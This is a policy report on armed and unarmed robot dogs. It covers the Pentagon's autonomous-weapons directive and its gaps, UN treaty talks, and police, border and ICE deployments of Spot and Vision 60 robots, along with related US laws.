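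*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argued that software that selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a gun that a person fires could still belong in the autonomous weapons debate if software chose the target.

Even a hurried operator can prevent the worst mistakes, such as shooting a child who is plainly visible on the screen. Requiring approval also limits the killing to the speed at which a person can press a button. An army could measure how well operators catch other mistakes by mixing wrong targets into the software's proposals during a trial and counting how many the operators reject.

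### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though people often describe it in one of those ways. The latest publicly available version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", an ambiguity that Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised. The phrase has been central to the American position at the UN, according to CNAS (2023), another Washington research institute, and the Pentagon kept it unchanged when it revised the policy that year. A commander could exercise this judgment well before any shot, for instance by deciding where to switch a weapon on and for how long.

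The directive defines an autonomous weapon system much as campaigners do, and includes weapons that an operator can stop but that don't need one to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, prioritize them and even determine when to fire. A Vision 60 could therefore spot several people, aim at the one its operator picked and time the shot itself, and still count as semi-autonomous. A person controlled far more of this process on the 2021 robot.

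The Pentagon can also develop and use a robot dog that selects and shoots people by itself, provided senior officials approve it before formal development and again before fielding. They must check, among other things, that the weapon operates within the time and area its commander intended, that the design accounts for risks to people who aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from this review, such as defences against incoming missiles, but none of the exemptions covers a rifle meant for shooting people. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

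The directive covers the software change that campaigners fear. If the Army modified a remotely operated rifle to select its own targets, the new version would need both approvals. A gun designed to switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes would also need them.

These rules are weaker than they first appear. The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, and formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so the Army could apparently experiment with an autonomous rifle on a robot dog before it needed either approval. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon intends a weapon to work, so a gun that could choose its own targets is exempt from the review as long as the Pentagon doesn't intend to use it that way.

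Outsiders can't easily check whether the review system works. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since passed a section on notification of waivers, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The official who spoke to NOTUS in June 2026 said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This may be how American forces work in practice, but the directive's 2023 text does not require it. The directive also applies only to the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, law enforcement or border control.

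### The order to rewrite the directive

The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum blamed earlier administrations for slowing the military's use of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but it also called for AI systems that respect the chain of command. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that he was concerned a rushed update could cut testing short or limit commanders' and operators' ability to use their own judgment.

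Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he also thought Congress could usefully write the central role of human decisions into law. But reliability doesn't guarantee good judgment, because a rifle that hits every target its software selects can still hit people whom a careful soldier would have spared.

The 90 days ran out in early September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update on time, or what it changed.

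Congress may set its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, described a defence bill that a Senate committee approved on 10 June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and make the military record the data and logic behind each choice of target. After a shooting by a robot dog, these records could help investigators work out whether the operator chose the target or merely accepted the software's suggestion. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

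### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of government experts held its final session in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted a report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report did not reflect all the progress made but was good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

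That decision fell to a conference in November, where Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Russia blocked the negotiations (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Activists blamed the United States as well as Russia for the weaker wording, which left open whether any future rules would be binding.

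Countries have not yet agreed on an accord, so it is unclear whether one would cover a remotely operated robot dog. The talks are about lethal autonomous weapons, which by the usual definition do not include a rifle that a person aims and fires. Rules limited to autonomous weapons would probably not cover the 2021 robot unless someone modified it to choose its own targets.

Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that goes further. Its 2025 statement called for meaningful human control over "all weapons systems", which taken literally includes a remotely operated rifle. An army could keep using one, but the operators would have to know enough about each target to make a real decision. The campaign also wants to ban systems that target people, which Jones described as using sensors to do so. Negotiators would have to word that ban carefully, because the 2021 robot's thermal camera was also a sensor,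 although it only showed the operator a picture. The hardest case would be a gun whose software picks out a person and then waits for an operator to agree.

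## Police, border and immigration uses

The UN talks concern weapons for armed conflict, and different rules govern policing. In a war, a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Tennessee v. Garner*, however, American police may shoot a fleeing suspect only if they have good reason to believe that the suspect could kill or seriously injure someone. Critics therefore treat armed police robots as a separate danger, which a treaty about war might not cover.

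Officers who shoot someone often justify it by saying they were in danger. An officer steering an armed robot from behind a van is in much less danger, so that justification is weaker, though a threat to a hostage or other officers nearby could still justify shooting.

Critics also expect military equipment to reach the police, as Koditschek warned in 2021. The Pentagon has been passing surplus equipment to police forces since the 1990s. Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Emerging tech and AI* that there was "no doubt" that police and border forces would use killer robots too. The campaign mentioned police robot dogs when it warned against normalising new technology before considering the consequences. On this argument, people who get used to an unarmed robot at a bomb scare will object less when police add a gun. That is plausible, but the campaign offered no evidence for it.

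### Sending the robot in first

Police have a good reason to want these robots, armed or not, because a robot can enter a room before an officer does. Steinberg wrote that soldiers call a doorway with an unknown danger behind it a "fatal funnel" and that the first person through it takes most of the risk.

On 6 March 2024, Massachusetts state troopers sent Roscoe, a Boston Dynamics Spot, into a standoff in Barnstable after someone fired at police, according to Fortune's *Robot dog company celebrates its first shooting* (2024). A trooper steered Roscoe through the first two floors and into the basement. As it was about to open a door there, a man with a rifle came out of a bedroom and knocked the robot down, WHDH, a Boston television station, reported. He also shot it. The state police credited Roscoe with helping to end the standoff without bloodshed.

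The robot may have protected the man as well as the troopers. An officer confronted by a man with a rifle in a basement has perhaps a second to decide whether to shoot. A trooper watching on a screen can wait, because protecting a robot doesn't require killing anyone. But Roscoe was unarmed, so the case supports sending robots in first more than it supports arming them.

### Ghost Robotics at the border and in Wilkes-Barre

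In February 2022, about four months after the rifle display in Washington, the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it was bringing robot dogs to the Southwest to help patrol the border and stop smuggling. The robots, made by Ghost Robotics, could carry video cameras or night-vision sensors, according to a summary by Ben Franklin Technology Partners, which called the deal a "high-profile contract".

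Kenneally testified to a House of Representatives subcommittee in 2023 that the Vision 60 was guarding the perimeters of eight US Air Force bases. For Homeland Security, he mentioned only "field testing" with its science and technology office, not regular use by border agents.

Most of his testimony on the border described what the robot could do there. He said it could help find fentanyl and other drugs with a Raman spectroscopy sensor, which identifies a substance from the way it scatters laser light. He also said several hundred migrants drowned or died of heat stroke near the southern border each year, and that the robot could use a thermal camera to find people before they died. It could check the sensor data for anomalies itself or send the video to an operator. Migrants might welcome being rescued but still fear the robot's patrols, because the thermal camera could also find people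 hiding from agents.

Neither the border plans nor Kenneally's testimony mentioned a weapon on the robot. Accounts of the best-documented police use of a Vision 60, in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, in August 2025, don't mention one either. State police helped local officers search a house after a victim in hospital reported a physical and sexual assault. The suspect inside was armed. Police drove the robot around the house and, Kenneally told Steinberg, "basically started ramming into the back door with it." The distraction helped officers get in safely.

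The police used the robot to batter a door and unsettle the man behind it. Few people would object, given that he was armed, but the case shows that a robot without a weapon can do more than gather information.

### Spot and the rule against weapons

Boston Dynamics' Spot is much more common in American policing. Kelly reported in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (2025) that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams used it. Unlike Ghost Robotics, Boston Dynamics forbids its customers to arm the robot. Its *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) bars them from using Spot to "harm or intimidate any person or animal", as a weapon, or to enable a weapon. Ramming a suspect's door, as the police did in Wilkes-Barre, might well count as intimidation under that clause.

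The rule is a promise by the buyer and does not physically prevent anyone from arming Spot. The robot can carry about 14 kg, nearly twice the weight of the SPUR rifle. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump Is Adding Terrifying Robotic Technology to His Arsenal Against Americans*, recounted that the art collective MSCHF bought a Spot in 2021, mounted a paintball gun on it and let internet users fire it. A customer who breaks the rule voids the warranty. According to Lawrence, Boston Dynamics may also cut off software, service and repairs, and buyers must cover the company's costs if someone sues over an injury from a prohibited use. These penalties would hurt a police department that depends on the robot, but they apply after the misuse has occurred.

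Boston Dynamics has had trouble deciding what counts as a weapon. In 2026 it agreed to sell Spot robots to a firm that supplies police departments, and its internal ethics committee approved the sale, Semafor reported. Employees objected because police could fit the robots with flash-bang grenades, which stun people with light and noise, and might use the robots against protesters. One employee cited a raid, unrelated to Boston Dynamics, in which a flash-bang landed in a toddler's crib and critically injured the child. Several employees objected at a companywide meeting, and the company backed out of the sale shortly afterwards. A spokesperson later told Semafor that the deal had risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge". But the spokesperson also said that its terms had ruled out protest control, and that police would have used the robots only against armed or barricaded suspects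 or in hostage situations.

The cancellation is good evidence that a manufacturer can refuse to sell to police, a decision Ghost Robotics says governments should make. It also shows how much such a pledge depends on who interprets it, since the ethics committee had read the same one and approved the sale.

Police in New York began using a Spot, which they called Digidog, in 2020. It was unarmed, but opposition grew after they took it into a public-housing building in Manhattan, leading the department to end its $94,000 lease in 2021. The department bought two Spots in 2023. The purchase fits the campaigners' fear that people get used to such machines, though a new mayor had also taken office by then.

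Honolulu's police used Spot around homeless people more than 100 times, by Lawrence's count, for tasks that included temperature checks and remote interviews. A city can treat people as a hazard by sending a machine to deal with them, even if the machine only takes their temperature, so objections to this use have little to do with weapons.

Seattle's bomb squad bought its Spot for $360,000 with a federal grant that the city council approved in April 2026, after an assessment of privacy and security risks. An operator nearly a mile away can open a door with the robot's arm and put a suspected bomb in a safe container, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). The police said that the robot cannot carry weapons, does not use AI to make independent decisions and has no facial recognition. The sales contract does prohibit weapons, but the hardware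 can carry them, as the paintball gun showed. By November the department was planning to buy a second Spot, though it had not disclosed how often it had used the first.

### The immigration agency's purchase

On 27 August 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) published a plan to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spot robots and accessories. The agency requested a "remotely operated robotic capability for inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" in places that might be dangerous for its staff, according to Cox's *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots* (2026). ICE cited officer safety, as well as border and infrastructure security, according to ABC News' *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (2026).

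ICE did not mention weapons, and The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026) found nothing in the record to suggest them. The agency planned to buy the robots without competing bids, using a simplified process for off-the-shelf goods. It listed the place of work as Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, but did not explain why. Berkemeyer reported in The Daily Wire that a senior Homeland Security official had told NBC News the robots would not make arrests.

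The plan was only a forecast, but by late September ICE had a contract to use Spot to search hazardous places such as border tunnels, according to *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026). The number of robots is uncertain. The Next Web estimated that it was in the low tens, based on a list price of about $75,000, but at Seattle's price ICE's budget would buy between two and five. The petition *Boston Dynamics, Pull the Plug* gave the number as four without citing a source, and elsewhere described the sale as only planned.

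Caldwell (2026) reports in *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* that ICE posted a separate market-research notice for "quadruped unmanned ground vehicles", with draft specifications and no guarantee of an order. The phrase is almost identical to Ghost Robotics' own term for the Vision 60. If ICE places an order, Ghost Robotics would be an obvious bidder, and the company does not share Boston Dynamics' objection to weapons.

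Commentators and campaigners fear that ICE will arm its robots. Lawrence argued that once ICE owned the machines, it could build mounts for guns or explosives, and that the commander, operator and manufacturer could then each blame someone else for a killing. The petitioners feared that the robots would spy on people, knock down doors and spray "toxic irritants", and asked Massachusetts to take back a $25 million tax credit from Boston Dynamics. ICE could physically arm a Spot, but neither Lawrence nor the petitioners produced evidence that it intends to.

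Boston Dynamics responded that it strictly prohibits "any attempted weaponization" of its robots, in a statement published by WHDH (2026). Patrick Eddington, a senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, doubted that the manufacturer could do much to stop misuse as it happened. He told FedScoop that if agents used the robots to corral migrants, for example, the practical checks would be the agent at the controls, how the government had set up the network, and lawsuits or public pressure afterwards, "not a vendor override". Corralling migrants would not require a gun, and it seems a more likely misuse than the armed robot that Lawrence described.

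### Dallas and San Francisco

American police have already killed someone with a robot, though not with a robot dog. In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas shot and killed five police officers, then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation failed, police put about a pound of plastic explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the charge. Officers chose the target and controlled the robot throughout. A grand jury later declined to charge them.

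Dallas is a better precedent for the ethics of armed police robots than for their technology. The police improvised a weapon from a bomb-disposal robot, which shows that an agency's reason for buying a robot does not limit how it uses the robot in an emergency. The case for using it was unusually strong because the man had killed five people, was still armed and threatened anyone who approached. Few standoffs are like that, and a department with a ready-made armed robot might more readily use it in a less desperate one.

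On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and that risk outweighed any other option. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might use them to deliver explosives. Their robots were bomb-disposal and reconnaissance machines on wheels or tracks, and people would have controlled them throughout. A week later, after protests, the board barred deadly force by robot for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

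The protests show that opponents were organised, but not how many people in the city agreed with them. The study of tweets about Boston Dynamics' unarmed robots also doesn't settle what people think of armed police robots.

### Laws on arming police robots

San Francisco held its vote because Assembly Bill 481, a California law passed in 2021, requires police to get approval from local elected officials for their policies on military equipment. The law counts remotely controlled ground vehicles as military equipment even when they are unarmed. It gives the public a chance to object, as San Franciscans did, but a city can still approve an armed robot. The law covers only state and local police, so it does not bind ICE.

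A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023 would have made it illegal to make, sell or operate a robot with a weapon mounted on it. Boston Dynamics and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported the bill. It exempted the US military and its contractors, and would have let bomb squads use armed robots to destroy explosives. It would also have required police to get a warrant before sending a robot anywhere an officer would need a warrant to go. Legislators did not pass the bill before their session ended, and it is unclear what has happened to the proposal since.

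Congress does not appear to have passed any law specifically against arming police robots, but the constitutional limits on deadly force still apply to an officer who fires through one. In June 2026 Jason Fiorillo, Boston Dynamics' chief lawyer, asked Congress for national rules on robots, with "clear prohibitions on misuse". In *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (Fiorillo, 2026), he also asked for federal law to override state law on matters such as safety standards and commercial deployment. Depending on the wording, that could replace differing state rules with a national ban on armed robots, or prevent a state from adopting a stricter ban than Congress would.

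Fiorillo had a commercial reason to want federal action, since much of the testimony warned about cheaper Chinese competitors. But the testimony also showed a limit to Boston Dynamics' own rule, because a police department that disliked the company's terms could buy from someone else. Police in Topeka, Kansas, and Port St. Lucie, Florida, were among those who had recently bought Chinese robot dogs, and an American company was selling a flamethrower-equipped robot dog that Fiorillo identified as a rebranded Unitree.
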